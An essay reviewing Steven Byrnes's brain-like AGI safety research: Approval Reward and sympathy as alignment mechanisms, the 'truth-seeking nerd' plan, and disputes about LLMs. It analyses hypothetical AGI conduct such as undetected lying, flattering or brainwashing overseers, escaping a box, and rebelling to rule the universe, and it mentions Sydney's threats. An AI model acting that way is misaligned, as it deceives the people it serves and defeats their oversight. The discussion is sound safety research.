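In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that Approval Reward plays a much larger part in human life than sympathy does. It makes people seek credit, avoid blame and want admiration. It also makes them follow norms, mainly those of people they look up to. For example, 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds rather than 40-year-olds. He suspects that even people who think they are rebelling against all norms got theirs from somewhere else, perhaps from film characters.

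Pride arises because the circuit responds to thoughts as well as events. If your friends like baggy jeans, you can get a faint version of their approval by imagining them seeing you in yours. This is so easy that Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if some people did it 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. When someone important to him compliments something he has published, he gets a strong urge to reread it. While writing the post, he realised that when he rereads, he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

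Over the years, the habit affects what people think they really want. Suppose you like both reading in bed and walking alone. If your friends admire outdoor types, you will probably think of the walks as your own choice and the reading as a bad habit. If your friends are bookish, you will probably think the opposite. Byrnes thinks this division also predicts what people use willpower for and how they would change themselves if they could. The last prediction is important for an AGI because it may be able to change itself.

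One reader doubted that Approval Reward could explain why people punish others for breaking norms. Punishing a liar impresses your friends only if they already see punishment as a sign that you value honesty, so the drive could keep the practice going but not start it. Byrnes suggested that the practice starts with ordinary conflicts. Suppose Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Each sister makes the other's evening worse, and they get angry. Everyone learns from such conflicts that people get angry about things they care about, so you can then show a friend that you value honesty by getting angry at a liar. The reader found this plausible but noted that it depends on how the brain updates its friend-or-enemy setting, which Byrnes still can't explain.

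Another reader felt that Byrnes was "adding more gears" to his model with each answer, and proposed experiments. In one, researchers would measure tiny movements of people's brows and cheeks while directing their attention to a rival's good and bad points in turn. Byrnes said some of his answers were early brainstorming, but he doubted that such experiments were worth doing, because he could easily explain either result. This is a fair criticism of many psychology experiments, but it is also a weakness of his theory, because its success in explaining everyday life is less impressive if it can explain either result.

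Byrnes applied the idea to AI in December 2025, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*. Some safety researchers expect powerful AIs to seek power ruthlessly, while others reply that neither people nor LLMs behave like that. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward explains much of the gap between the theory and human experience. For example, people are often helpful and deferential, and don't mind their goals changing as they grow older. An AGI without the drive might not share these traits. In the comments, Byrnes said he had not meant to present an AGI with Approval Reward as "definitely a great plan".

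### Why an AGI would need both drives

The July notes assume that programmers have built a brain-like AGI that pursues its reward with no concern for people, and that they could easily make it far more powerful. The programmers know they have a problem and ask Byrnes what code to write. In this scenario, the AGI needs little computing power, other groups are a few months or at most two years behind, and attempts to pause AI development have already failed. Byrnes thinks this would probably end in human extinction, but he still wants to find the plans that are "doomed" rather than "super-doomed".

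He would leave out the two rewards for enemies by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting permanently at "friend". An AGI without spite could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. However, the human circuit works by matching other people's feelings to one's own, so an AGI that had never felt spite might misread it in people. Developers might have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training. One commenter on the notes expected friendship and enmity to develop from the same processes, and thought the more capable a system became, the more it would resist attempts to separate them.

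Sympathy Reward alone would produce what Byrnes calls "ruthless bliss-maxxing". An AGI that wanted only for people to feel good might strap everyone to tables with heroin drips. Or it might kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", hypothetical matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. He admits there are worse futures, but he wants people to be able to go on living normal lives or become something very different, whichever they prefer.

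Approval Reward would push against this outcome. Sympathy mainly creates consequentialist desires, about how the world turns out, while pride creates desires closer to virtue ethics, about what sort of agent to be. An AGI that was proud of respecting people's wishes would have a reason not to strap them to tables, even if they would enjoy it.

Another approach is to give a ruthless optimiser a better goal. Byrnes does not know how to install a complicated goal that he can only describe in words, such as doing what people would want if they knew more. He has ideas for installing simpler goals, but those goals seem useless or dangerous. An AGI that wants people to like its answers now will tell them what they want to hear. If it wants them to be pleased in the long run, it has a reason to take over the world and brainwash them. He concludes that an AGI's honesty and helpfulness have to come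 from its pride in being honest and helpful.

Byrnes finds the effects of Approval Reward harder to predict than those of sympathy, and the effects of the two combined harder still. The notes cover three ways the combination might fail.

### Whom the AGI would care about

The first danger, which Byrnes had raised before, is that an AGI might feel nothing for people or waste its sympathy on teddy bears. Humans make both kinds of mistake. Byrnes considers Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA, an example of misplaced sympathy.

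Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of moving decide the clear cases, but culture and motivation affect the rest. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post, or because their friends do. Byrnes also speculates that realistic statues seemed alive to adults in the ancient Near East until sometime between 1300 and 800 BC, which would explain why people in Mesopotamia dressed and fed their idols.

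An AGI's programmers could choose its detectors, and Byrnes leans towards tuning them to humans only. He expects animals to do well enough because most people want them to, at least when it requires no sacrifice. This is not very reassuring about farm animals, since treating them well usually does require some. A commenter suggested that an AGI's concern might also fade with distance, so that it cared intensely about one nation and hardly at all about people far away.

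Better detectors also wouldn't remove the motive to ignore the suffering of others. If other people's suffering is unpleasant for the AGI, it has the same reason as a human to decide that those people don't really count. Byrnes says that people make such choices all the time, mostly unconsciously, and partly based on which option feels better.

### Virtue when nobody can catch you

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether people are good only because they might get caught. He presents the question as a dialogue between an imagined pessimist and an imagined optimist.

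The pessimist starts with the theory that people mostly act to gain prestige. He doesn't think the theory is quite right, but he argues that a superintelligence with that motive would turn humans into adoring fans, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more. Byrnes's own honesty seems to fit the theory. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. This deters him because getting caught is at least slightly plausible, but a superintelligence could find lies that it had no plausible chance of being caught in. On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation only among agents of roughly equal power, who can catch and shame one another.

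The optimist replies that people also want to be the sort of person a cartoon character or Jesus would approve of. They can't be hoping to manipulate the cartoon character, because it doesn't exist. (The pessimist points out that some people write fan fiction in which their hero compliments them.)

Byrnes had developed the optimist's point in March 2026, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. The title refers to alignment researcher Paul Christiano's idea of AIs that do only what their supervisors would want, and to IDA, his proposed method for building them, which Byrnes rejects. An AI that chooses plans by how highly a person will rate the results has a reason to deceive or brainwash that person. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, observed that this reason disappears if the person as they are now judges the plan beforehand, because they don't want to be brainwashed.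 But no human could judge millions of plans, many involving technology they had never heard of, so the AI would need a learned stand-in for its supervisor.

Byrnes thinks pride gives people such a stand-in. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into believing Alex is honest, and Hugh would then think well of him. But when Alex considers this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it now. That makes the plan feel bad, so Alex drops it unless some other motive outweighs the feeling.

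A commenter on that post asked what would correct the imagined Hugh if he came to approve of the wrong things. Byrnes answered that the post offered no plan for aligning an AGI and that he didn't have one. He only wanted to understand how some people sometimes stick to a virtue when they are confident nobody will find out, or even when the people they care about most will despise them for it. If a few people do this, a brain can do it, and he can study how.

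In the July dialogue, the pessimist argues that imagined approval may work for a while, but people who have no social contact or hold unchecked power do start behaving abnormally. The optimist hopes that this need for real feedback depends on a setting that programmers could change. He then returns to Byrnes's honesty, noting that Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet hardly minds annoying someone by disagreeing in public when he is confident that he is right. So Byrnes seems to fear falling short of his own standard, because he is proud of being honest and correct.

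Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only under the right conditions. His evidence is mainly introspection by one man who describes himself as more neurotic than most. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes writes that Approval Reward discourages people from breaking a norm in secret, at least in the short term, because the situation resembles earlier ones in which they got caught. He compares this to feeling anxious while sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. But some of his other observations support the pessimist. He gives reasons to expect people to break norms when they are confident of getting away with it. In the same post, he explains that powerful people surround themselves with flatterers because they can choose their company, flattery feels good, and their subordinates badly want their approval. An AGI with unlimited power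 over people would have even more choice of company.

### Whether the pursuit of pleasure would win

The third danger is that an AGI whose sympathy makes it want hedonium could get it without ever breaking the norms it is proud of following. It might gradually change those norms until people accepted hedonium. Safety researchers call a similar problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". If developers forbid one harmful plan, a system that still has the same goal looks for the closest plan they haven't forbidden.

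Byrnes described this worry in May 2026 in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, where he looked for a precise definition of manipulation. An AGI that never manipulated people could not steer their norms this way, but he found no definition that worked. People tend to say that someone manipulated Ahmed if Ahmed's action seems to come from that person's free will instead of his own. Byrnes thinks this rests on a mistaken idea of free will, since everyone's desires have outside causes. The better an AGI could predict Ahmed, the less sense the distinction would make to it.

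The alternatives Byrnes considered also have problems. Penalising an AGI whenever it changes what someone wants would discourage it from telling them true things. One could compare its influence with what people would conclude on their own with unlimited time to think, but Byrnes has no idea how to make a brain-like AGI care about that. He also rejects an AGI that doesn't care what people end up believing, because he doubts it could explain anything new and difficult to them.

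The July notes therefore return to whether pride can hold out against the other desires. The pessimist says that virtues are "squishy and slippery", especially when they depend on human opinions that the AGI can influence. The optimist replies that the pessimist is treating the AGI's virtuous side as stupid. That side would notice that the AGI's actions were slowly changing human culture, disapprove, and vote against those actions. When the pessimist points out that human culture has drifted with hardly any forethought, the optimist answers that nobody is in charge of human culture, whereas a single dominant superintelligence could plan.

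The pessimist accuses the optimist of cheating, because virtuous motives were supposed to be safe because they were not about the future, but now they include planning ahead. The optimist replies that he always expected a mixture of motives, and that an AGI could see its life as a story that includes both being kind now and leading people to a good future. The pessimist thinks these two aims will still conflict, and sees no reason why the AGI would give the future enough weight when they do.

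The optimist's last argument is that some intermediate strength of Sympathy Reward should be useful without overriding everything else, since the AGI maximises pleasure if the reward is strong enough and is unaffected if it is weak enough. The pessimist more or less accepts this, but says it doesn't help much if nobody knows the right setting. Byrnes concludes that the problem is not unsolvable in principle, but could still ruin the plan in practice.

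The argument about strength may also be too simple, because very strong sympathy can make someone shut people out. Under *Social drives 2*, a reader described being so overwhelmed by other people's feelings in childhood that they learned to suppress the reaction, and now feel little for others. Byrnes compared this to litter in a park, where you might pick up one piece, but if someone has spread a whole dumpster's worth of trash, you go to another part of the park. A setting that works for a weak AGI might also stop working once the AGI gets better at finding ways around its own scruples.

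Other researchers hope to use virtue-like motives without copying human ones. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the motives need not be human-like as long as the AI behaves safely in every dangerous situation it actually meets. The essay concedes that this doesn't settle the worry about unblocked strategies.

### Two routes to pride

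For pride to keep an AGI honest, developers have to make it proud of honesty. Byrnes uses the example of Bob, a wine connoisseur, to describe two ways people come to be proud of a trait. On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends or favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine, so he learns about it and feels proud. On the "desire-first" route, he starts out loving to drink wine, and this gradually becomes part of how he sees himself.

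Byrnes is less sure how the desire-first route works, and suggests two mechanisms. In the first, Bob sees someone else enthuse about wine, finds it exciting and starts to admire them. Approval Reward then makes him proud to be a person they would admire. In the second, Bob's own excitement carries over into his sense of how other people feel when he talks about wine. This resembles the case of the boy who was delighted to share his Zelda discoveries with an unimpressed father. Byrnes used to explain such cases as a mistaken belief that others share one's tastes, but a clever AGI would soon correct a mistake. He now leans towards some kind of "cross-talk" between thoughts, which might last. He wants to settle this question because the desire-first route may depend on the answer.

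The desire-first route could be useful when the original desire differs from the virtue it leads to, since an AGI that already loves honesty doesn't need to be proud of it. Byrnes thinks that people who hate confusion and love to understand things can come to take pride in being honest and clear with others, and he explains his own scruples this way. Hating confusion would not make an AGI safe by itself, because any agent with goals wants to avoid being confused, but pride in telling people the truth might help a lot.

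The person-first route gives developers less control than it seems to. They could choose Hugh as the person whose approval the AGI wants, but not which of his preferences it would learn to satisfy. Hugh expresses approval every time he approves, but the AGI's honesty is only sometimes the reason, so the AGI would probably learn to come across well. Stopping the learning early would not help, because Byrnes still expects an AGI to learn the wrong lesson first, which in this case is how to seem honest.

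Byrnes admits that he is proposing an AGI rather like himself, and attributes this less to narcissism than to "comfort born of familiarity". He also argues that if the scenario in his notes comes true, he will have understood the problem better than anyone else on Earth, so it would make sense to copy the part of his temperament that led to that understanding. This argument is weak because being right about brain-like AGI would not show that his temperament was the reason. He also says that plenty of people with a temperament like his disagree with one another.

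His pessimist finds the mechanism terrifying because it is a "Rube Goldberg plan" that is supposed to keep working despite new technology, enormous power and self-modification. His optimist is encouraged that an idea Byrnes would never have invented came from the human example, and hopes for a simpler theory that includes it as a special case.

To build such an AGI, programmers would first need its concepts for human feelings in a form the reward function could use. Byrnes leans towards finding them by the YouTube method from Plan Type 1. Programmers would also have to make the AGI pay attention to people, much as the human circuit does. It could develop sympathy from videos, but Approval Reward requires live people who can judge it, for example by asking it to solve a problem and saying "great!" when it does. Byrnes wants this real approval despite the risk of flattery, because the AGI is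 supposed to share its insights with these people. He also thinks wanting their approval has good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness.

### The truth-seeking nerd

Byrnes also works backwards from what the AGI would have to achieve, and says he feels boxed in by three constraints. The technical constraint is that developers must know how to give the AGI the motives they choose. The strategic constraint is that the AGI must help protect the world, within months and not years, from other AGIs that could wipe out humanity. An AGI that safely cures cancer doesn't meet this constraint, because another group will soon build a more dangerous AGI. The third constraint is buy-in, meaning that people must be willing to carry out the plan. Byrnes expects most teams building brain-like AGI to dismiss the risk of extinction, so they would reject a plan that sounds extreme.

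His tentative favourite is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would have read-only access to every book and website, work out what to do about superintelligence and discuss the options with people. It would keep arguing when it thought they were making an important mistake. He says of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but likes the other plans even less:

| What the AGI would want | Can developers build it? | Would it protect the world? | Would people accept it? |
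|---|---|---|---|
| To understand the situation and explain it | Byrnes has a vague idea how | Only if people believe it and act | Very likely |
| To solve one self-contained engineering problem | Probably no easier | He knows of no problem that would be enough | Not if the project sounds crazy or illegal |
| To deal with the danger by itself | Harder, because its values would decide the whole future | Yes | Perhaps, if its makers expect only a kind AGI |
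| To help people with whatever they are already doing | Harder, because it would tend to flatter or manipulate them | Doubtful, since few people are working on this danger | He gives no verdict |

Byrnes usually criticises proposals to let AIs do alignment research, but he says this one is different because humans would have to solve most of technical alignment before building the nerd, which would then mainly think about how to defend the world. Developers would still have to solve the hard problem of making an AGI honest. The plan's advantage is that the AGI would have to give good advice rather than decide the future by itself.

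This could still go wrong in many ways. The AGI might be mistaken or get stuck, though Byrnes hopes developers could make it better than any human at seeking the truth. If it cares too much about the future, it will escape and act on its own, and if it cares too little, it won't concentrate on what is important. He thinks there is a workable level of concern between the two because some people seem to have found it.

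Byrnes worries most that the AGI would be right and people would ignore it. He suspects that protecting the world will require something drastic and unpopular, and he doesn't expect people to believe an AGI that tells them so. A good record in forecasting or mathematics could help. So could superhuman persuasion, but it would also make a dishonest AGI more dangerous.

### Two dilemmas and a correction

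Byrnes thinks he kept going in circles by rejecting each plan because of one side of a dilemma, then rejecting its replacement because of the other. The first is the dilemma between over-sculpting and under-sculpting, now applied to the gut reactions an AGI learns from labeled examples of good and bad. Whether developers let the AGI keep learning from new labels or stop it at some point, its reactions will eventually go wrong.

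The second dilemma is whether developers should fix some of the AGI's values in place, such as opposition to torture. If they don't, they can't predict what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. Fixing them would rule out moral growth and might make the AGI's values too brittle to survive those changes.

Both choices in each case seem unacceptable to Byrnes, which tempted him to conclude that technical alignment has no solution. He now calls that conclusion "dumb", because humanity would face the same dilemmas if AGI were impossible. He mostly prefers to let the AGI keep learning and its values keep changing, as people's do, and to trust it to use foresight to protect what it cares about. This works only if its values are good to begin with. The nerd plan would delay some of the trouble, since the AGI could think about new technologies before anyone built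 them, but Byrnes warns that armchair philosophy can also drastically change an agent's worldview.

In the same notes, he corrects his 2025 view, which loosely connected under-sculpting with kindness, as if stopping certain updates would make an agent less ruthless. He now thinks that stopping updates by itself leads to things like phobias and risk aversion. In his story about the button that kills distant aliens, he refuses to press it because his reward function responds to the belief that the aliens are happy. Developers would therefore have to make an AGI's reward depend on the right thoughts, because choosing when it stops learning would not be enough to make it kind.

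### Would a cautious AGI be enough?

In the comments on the July notes, one reader cited *Risk-Averse AIs*, a report by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley for the research organisation Forethought, and argued that developers don't need to give an AGI good values if they can make it risk-averse. An AGI that gains little extra satisfaction from vast resources should prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world. In one example, this reduces the price of good alignment work from 2% of the universe to $1.99.

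Byrnes, who had not read the whole report, answered with an invented case. A company keeps a risk-averse superintelligence in a box and asks it how to stop another firm from releasing a rogue one. It gets $500 if people like its advice, and it has three options:

| Option | Result for the AI |
|---|---|
| Rebel | 50% chance that it rules the universe; 50% chance that it gets nothing and a rogue AI crushes it |
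| Give advice that sounds good but won't work | It gets $500, and then a rogue AI crushes it |
| Give honest advice | X% chance that people accept the advice, so it gets $500 and stays safe; otherwise it gets nothing and a rogue AI crushes it |

If the worst outcome counts as zero, with X written as a fraction, the AI prefers honest advice to rebellion only when

X × value($500 and safety) > 0.5 × value(ruling the universe)

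Ruling the universe is worth at least as much to the AI as $500 and safety, so X has to be more than 50%. Risk aversion can narrow the gap between the two values, but it can't reverse their order. Byrnes expects protecting the world to be so hard that honest advice would probably not reach 50%. He also pointed out that an AI willing to accept later disaster for a guaranteed $500 might choose flattery for the same reason it chose not to rebel.

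The commenter agreed that Byrnes had "genuinely found a flaw", but thought the plan could still work. The commenter argued that people would eventually trust the AI enough to let it act without their approval. Honest work would then succeed almost every time, so a sufficiently cautious AI would prefer it even to a rebellion with a 99% chance of success. Developers could also train nearly all AIs this way at little cost, so there might be no rogue AI to stop.

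Byrnes replied that an AI free to act without approval doesn't need to rebel, because "the prison doors are open". It would probably stop other rogue AIs to protect itself, but it would then be a rogue AI too. If people kept checking its plans, they might reject the good ones, and the AI would again have a reason to flatter them. He also doubted that offering $500 would let a company influence an AI that already had 100 sources of income.

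In a final reply, the commenter said that such an AI responds to a fixed payment the same way however rich it is, which is true of the standard formula for constant risk aversion. The commenter also proposed giving the AI control of the account that pays it, so that cooperating would never be riskier than rebelling. That would remove one motive for rebellion, but an AI that controls its own payments and acts without approval can pursue whatever else it wants, and its caution doesn't make it care what happens to people.

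## The 2026 review and the plans for 2027

Byrnes published his fourth review on 4 December 2026. He copied the background section from the previous year's *My AGI safety research* "with minor updates". It begins with the same claims about the cortex's learning algorithm and its advantage over LLMs, but now refers readers to the first of his "Foom & Doom" posts for the argument.

Byrnes kept the old epigraph about succeeding at something unimportant and added a second one, based on a meme about the television comedy *The Good Place*. In the original scene, Jason hears that he can have a mythical animal and hopes for a penguin. When Eleanor tells him that penguins are real, he thinks she is just being hopeful and assures her that they are real to him too. Byrnes's version replaces the penguin with a "robustly positive AI x-risk intervention", meaning a way of reducing existential risk ("x-risk")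 from AI that one can count on to do more good than harm.

The original joke works because everyone knows Eleanor is right. In the new version she might be fooling herself, since efforts to make AI safer can also backfire. The first epigraph is about work that succeeds without mattering, and the second raises the possibility that work that matters may make things worse. Byrnes has this problem in his own research: he holds back ideas that might help someone build AGI sooner, and in 2022 a reader warned him that a careless developer could misuse a published reward function.

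### From alignment to arguments about AI

By the end of August, Byrnes had published 19 posts on LessWrong in 2026. One of the two tasks he had set himself for the year was to apply his theory of social instincts to AGI. He spent four months on this and published three of the posts from it, ending with the long July notes.

In the five weeks after the notes, he turned to broader disputes about AI, publishing five posts on what he means by AGI, whether autonomous AIs will eventually found and run almost all companies, how LLMs learn, why reinforcement learning and search are "a terrifying way to build AGI", and what can go wrong with LLMs. The last, *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment*, was his most popular post of the year up to then. A loss function is the number that training minimises, and the title links four of them to four kinds of bad behaviour.

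That post received 382 points on LessWrong, compared with 74 for the July notes. The votes are poor evidence of which is more valuable, because the notes take about 42 minutes to read and the other post takes six. But far fewer people seem to have engaged with the work central to his agenda than with his commentary on systems he considers a side issue.

### The revised introduction

LLMs also take up more of his introductory series than he would like. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the January announcement of his first major edits in 18 months, he calls them "officially off-topic" but says he keeps having to mention them in more places. When he wrote the series in early 2022, he hardly needed to argue that AIs exploit loopholes in their instructions, because everyone in the field had seen it happen. Chatbots then led many people to think this problem was solved, so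 he added a section explaining why he thinks the solution won't carry over to brain-like AGI.

He also expanded his explanation of how far he thought AI still had to go. Some enthusiasts ask what could be left once a model can answer every question on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of extremely hard expert questions. Byrnes answers with his test of founding a company and running it for years without help. If people were like the LLMs of January 2026, he writes, they could do narrow parts of this job, but other intelligent beings, perhaps angels, would have to keep stepping in to assign tasks and keep the project on track. Exam results can't show whether a system would pass his test, because it requires working independently for a long time.

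Byrnes also added a reply to people who say that brain-like AGI makes no sense because intelligence requires a body and a society. He points to Christopher Nolan, an acclaimed author and poet who had quadriplegia all his life. If some aspect of having a body matters, he thinks programmers could give an AGI a virtual body, a robot or simulated hormones. As for society, billions of people developed language, science and a $100 trillion economy from nothing, and he thinks billions of brain-like AGIs could do the same. He would count such a group as one AGI that needs many more chips.

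This argument is a good answer to the claim that a machine could never do what people do. But Byrnes defines brain-like algorithms as capable of everything intelligent that people and their societies can do, so the argument gives no reason to think that anyone will build such an algorithm.

Byrnes is very unsure when superintelligent brain-like AGI might arrive, and jokes that his prediction is "between zero and infinity years". When forced to be specific, he says he expects it in 5 to 25 years, then adds that it could take longer or come sooner. In December 2025 he had no alignment plan he believed in, and at the low end of that range he would have until early 2031 to find one.

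Byrnes criticizes people who treat this uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. He complains of an "insane bizarro-world reversal" of Pascal's wager, in which people refuse to prepare for a catastrophe until they are more than 99.9% sure it will happen. The original wager holds that even a small chance that God exists is reason enough to believe, because so much is at stake. Byrnes has a point, but uncertainty still matters for deciding which preparations to make, because a person can take the risk from AI seriously and doubt that it will come from brain-like AGI.

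In the revision, Byrnes also describes more fully who agrees with him that the cortex learns from scratch. The closest view to his own that he has found is in *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), where George Ellis and Mark Solms divide the brain into "hard-wired" and "soft-wired" domains along a boundary similar to his. He regrets that the book got so little attention. His opponents include people who speak of "evolutionary pretraining", the idea that evolution prepares the cortex much as engineers pretrain a model, so that it can do useful things from the start. If they are right, some human motives might come from the cortex itself, and a search confined to the hypothalamus and brainstem would miss them.

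According to an automated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the new conclusion makes reward function design a research priority, alongside understanding how human social instincts work. This fits the call for a new field that Byrnes made a month earlier.

### Why Byrnes expects ruthless AI

In February, Byrnes published *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He uses "ruthless sociopath" for the kind of AGI in the July scenario, which cares only about its reward and will readily lie, cheat and cover its tracks to get it.

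In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Byrnes names three arguments for expecting such an AI, based on external competition, internal competition and training. He calls all three "directionally valid", which is weaker than calling any of them conclusive.

Each name seems to match an argument he makes elsewhere. He writes that careful companies may lose to careless ones, that an AGI's desires about results may overwhelm its desires about how to behave, and that training can reward an AI for every lie that nobody catches.

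The best reply is Byrnes's own argument, which he has made since 2021, that an agent can avoid instrumental convergence if, like people, it also has desires that are not about future results. His imagined optimist repeats the point in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. On this view, developers will get ruthless agents if they don't know how to write a better reward function, and research could change that.

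The human example is a better reply to some of the three arguments than to others. It shows that one mind can combine ambition with scruples, which counts against the idea that desires about results must always win. But it doesn't show that a company with a scrupulous AGI could keep up with one whose AGI had none. If scruples make an AGI even slightly less effective, an AGI with a perfect reward function could still lose in the market, and preventing that would take laws or agreements between companies.

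*RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, from late July, concerns the kind of system that Byrnes thinks is most likely to be ruthless. "Search" means trying out many actions or plans and keeping whichever scores best. Byrnes had argued in January that LLMs are fairly well behaved because they imitate people, but that this imitation also keeps them from discovering things far beyond what people already know. If so, developers who want more capable systems will have to give up some of that safety. The most direct counterexample would be an LLM that went well beyond human knowledge and was still as well behaved as before.

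Byrnes also tried to be fair to people who worry less than he does in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, published in June. The debate is over whether powerful AIs will turn against people in extreme ways, such as by plotting to take control, or will only have faults that developers can fix as they appear.

### Less hope for Plan Type 1

By July 2026, Byrnes was "much more pessimistic" about Plan Type 1 (planting a desire directly) than about Plan Type 2 (borrowing from human social instincts).

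One reason, the notes suggest, is that he thinks developers could make an AGI single-mindedly pursue only a few sorts of goal. The goal might be a single simple concept, something concrete, something the AGI can immediately check, or something to do with people's feelings.

One such goal is for people to like the AGI's answers. An AGI with this goal would be useless for planning how to align its successors, because it would try to convince people rather than be correct. Byrnes thinks there is plenty of evidence that it would succeed in convincing even experts. Alignment researchers disagree all the time, so many of them must already believe in wrong plans.

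He is more pessimistic about Plan Type 1, but he is not confident in Plan Type 2 either. In the July scenario, a pause has failed, and so have any attempts to copy human brains into computers, make people more intelligent or connect brains to machines. He limits his research to the technical problem, though he thinks cultural and other obstacles would probably doom humanity in this scenario even if he solved it.

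## The premise that language models will not reach AGI

Most of Byrnes's work is useful only if AGI comes from brain-like algorithms rather than LLMs. His 2022 review, published two weeks after ChatGPT came out, takes brain-like AGI as its subject without arguing that AGI will come from such algorithms.

In the 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes gives two reasons for not working on LLMs. The "diplomatic" one is that nobody has built AGI yet, by his definition, so nobody knows what kind of algorithm it will use. He argues that safety researchers should therefore prepare for several kinds, and that far fewer of them are preparing for the brain-like kind he studies. The "un-diplomatic" one is that he expects the training methods of 2024 to plateau before they transform the world, though he concedes that they hadn't plateaued yet. He guesses that researchers on broadly brain-like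 paths will succeed, while the others will fail or gradually converge on brain-like methods.

The 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research* keeps the diplomatic answer and the joke but rewords the prediction. Byrnes now expects LLMs to become "ever-more-amazing tools" that still can't manage a civilisation without people. He no longer mentions rivals converging on brain-like methods. He also measures the plateau against his own definition of AGI, and his test is whether a system can build a company to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. This version is easier to reconcile with rapid progress, since a tool can be very impressive and still fall far short of that test.

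Byrnes put the claim more strongly in a July 2026 reply to a reader. He wrote that people can do a kind of "figuring things out", especially over long periods, that LLMs can't, "not now and not ever". He said he was stating this opinion without defending it. The December 2026 edition of *My AGI safety research* still describes the brain's learning algorithm as "different from and more powerful than LLMs".

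His arguments are in other posts, beginning with the "Foom & Doom" pair of June 2025. In the first, Byrnes explains why he expects little warning. He thinks that once someone gets a brain-like algorithm working, superintelligence could follow within two years and a single system would end up dominant. He estimates that such a system will arrive in 5 to 25 years. If he is right about the speed, the lack of impressive brain-like systems today is only weak evidence against him, but his premise is also hard to test before it comes true.

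### Abilities copied from people

In the second post, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes considers why an AI might write something that forms part of a skilful plan. For an LLM, he thinks 99% of the explanation is that a person would write the same thing in similar circumstances. For a brain-like AGI, 99% of the explanation would be that the AI has a plan, which its past and present rewards made it want to carry out.

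LLMs learn to imitate in pretraining by predicting the next piece of a huge body of text. A model that has learned to predict the letter "a" will then write "a" in the same place. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior", because he thinks nothing like it happens in people. When you watch someone skateboard, your brain learns to predict sights and sounds, not which commands to send to your own legs. You only imitate people if you want to, so you might take up skateboarding if you admire the person, or avoid it if you despise them.

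After pretraining, companies train the model with reinforcement learning (RL). The kind that adds most to its abilities is RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answer to a maths problem, or runs its code, and rewards success. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in pretraining, but companies have since shifted towards large amounts of RL. This shift could undermine Byrnes's account, and in July 2026 he responded with *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*.

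One way he compares the two stages is by how much each raises the chance of success:

bits of selection = log₂(chance afterwards ÷ chance before)

In Byrnes's invented example, a model with random settings has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of doing a certain task. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, a gain of 322 bits, and RL then raises it to 90%, a gain of only about 10 more. Byrnes stresses that those 10 bits matter enormously in practice. He compares RL to an elephant in the room and imitation to Mount Everest. However, the measure favours whichever training comes first, because a model with random settings produces gibberish, and almost any training vastly improves on that. It is therefore a poor guide to how far the later stage can go.

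Some of his other evidence is more direct. A model can learn something from every word of the text it imitates, but in RLVR it may write thousands of words and learn only whether the answer was right. Byrnes estimates that if half of all training computation went to RLVR, it might supply just 0.01% of the information the model learns from. He would also expect much heavier RL to make models' reasoning drift towards gibberish, because nothing in the usual reward keeps it readable, but it is still fairly readable. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that when a model with RLVR could solve a problem, the version without it generally could too, given around a thousand tries. Byrnes warns against relying on such papers, because they tested older, openly available models, and he cites one by Liu and colleagues that reached the opposite conclusion.

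One reader objected that some information matters far more than the rest. Knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for doesn't affect how a model reasons or what it pursues, whereas RL might change both. Byrnes basically agreed, but replied that pretraining also gives a model something like goals. A model that continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat can act on that plan once it has tools.

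In another exchange, Byrnes explained how a small adjustment can let a model start solving a hopeless problem without any new kind of idea. If a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If RLVR raises the figure for each step to 95%, it will succeed about 36% of the time. But the same arithmetic suggests that a model limited to familiar steps could achieve a great deal by combining them reliably. That makes it harder to infer that LLMs will plateau from the premise that they mostly imitate.

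### Why LLMs are fairly nice

Byrnes thinks imitation also explains why LLMs are mostly cooperative. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he imagines dividing a model's behaviour into niceness that would last, niceness that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and incoherent or grumpy behaviour. People who write kindly on the internet are rarely planning to betray anyone, so pretraining produces far more of the first kind of niceness than the second. Training on human ratings then removes most of the grumpiness but can't distinguish between the two kinds of niceness, so their ratio stays about the same. Byrnes expects RLVR, which rewards success by any means, to increase the share of the treacherous kind.

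Byrnes gives the example of Sydney, Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, which made death threats even though Microsoft had trained it without any RL. He considers Sydney badly misaligned, but in a very human way, unlike the single-minded cheating of some later models.

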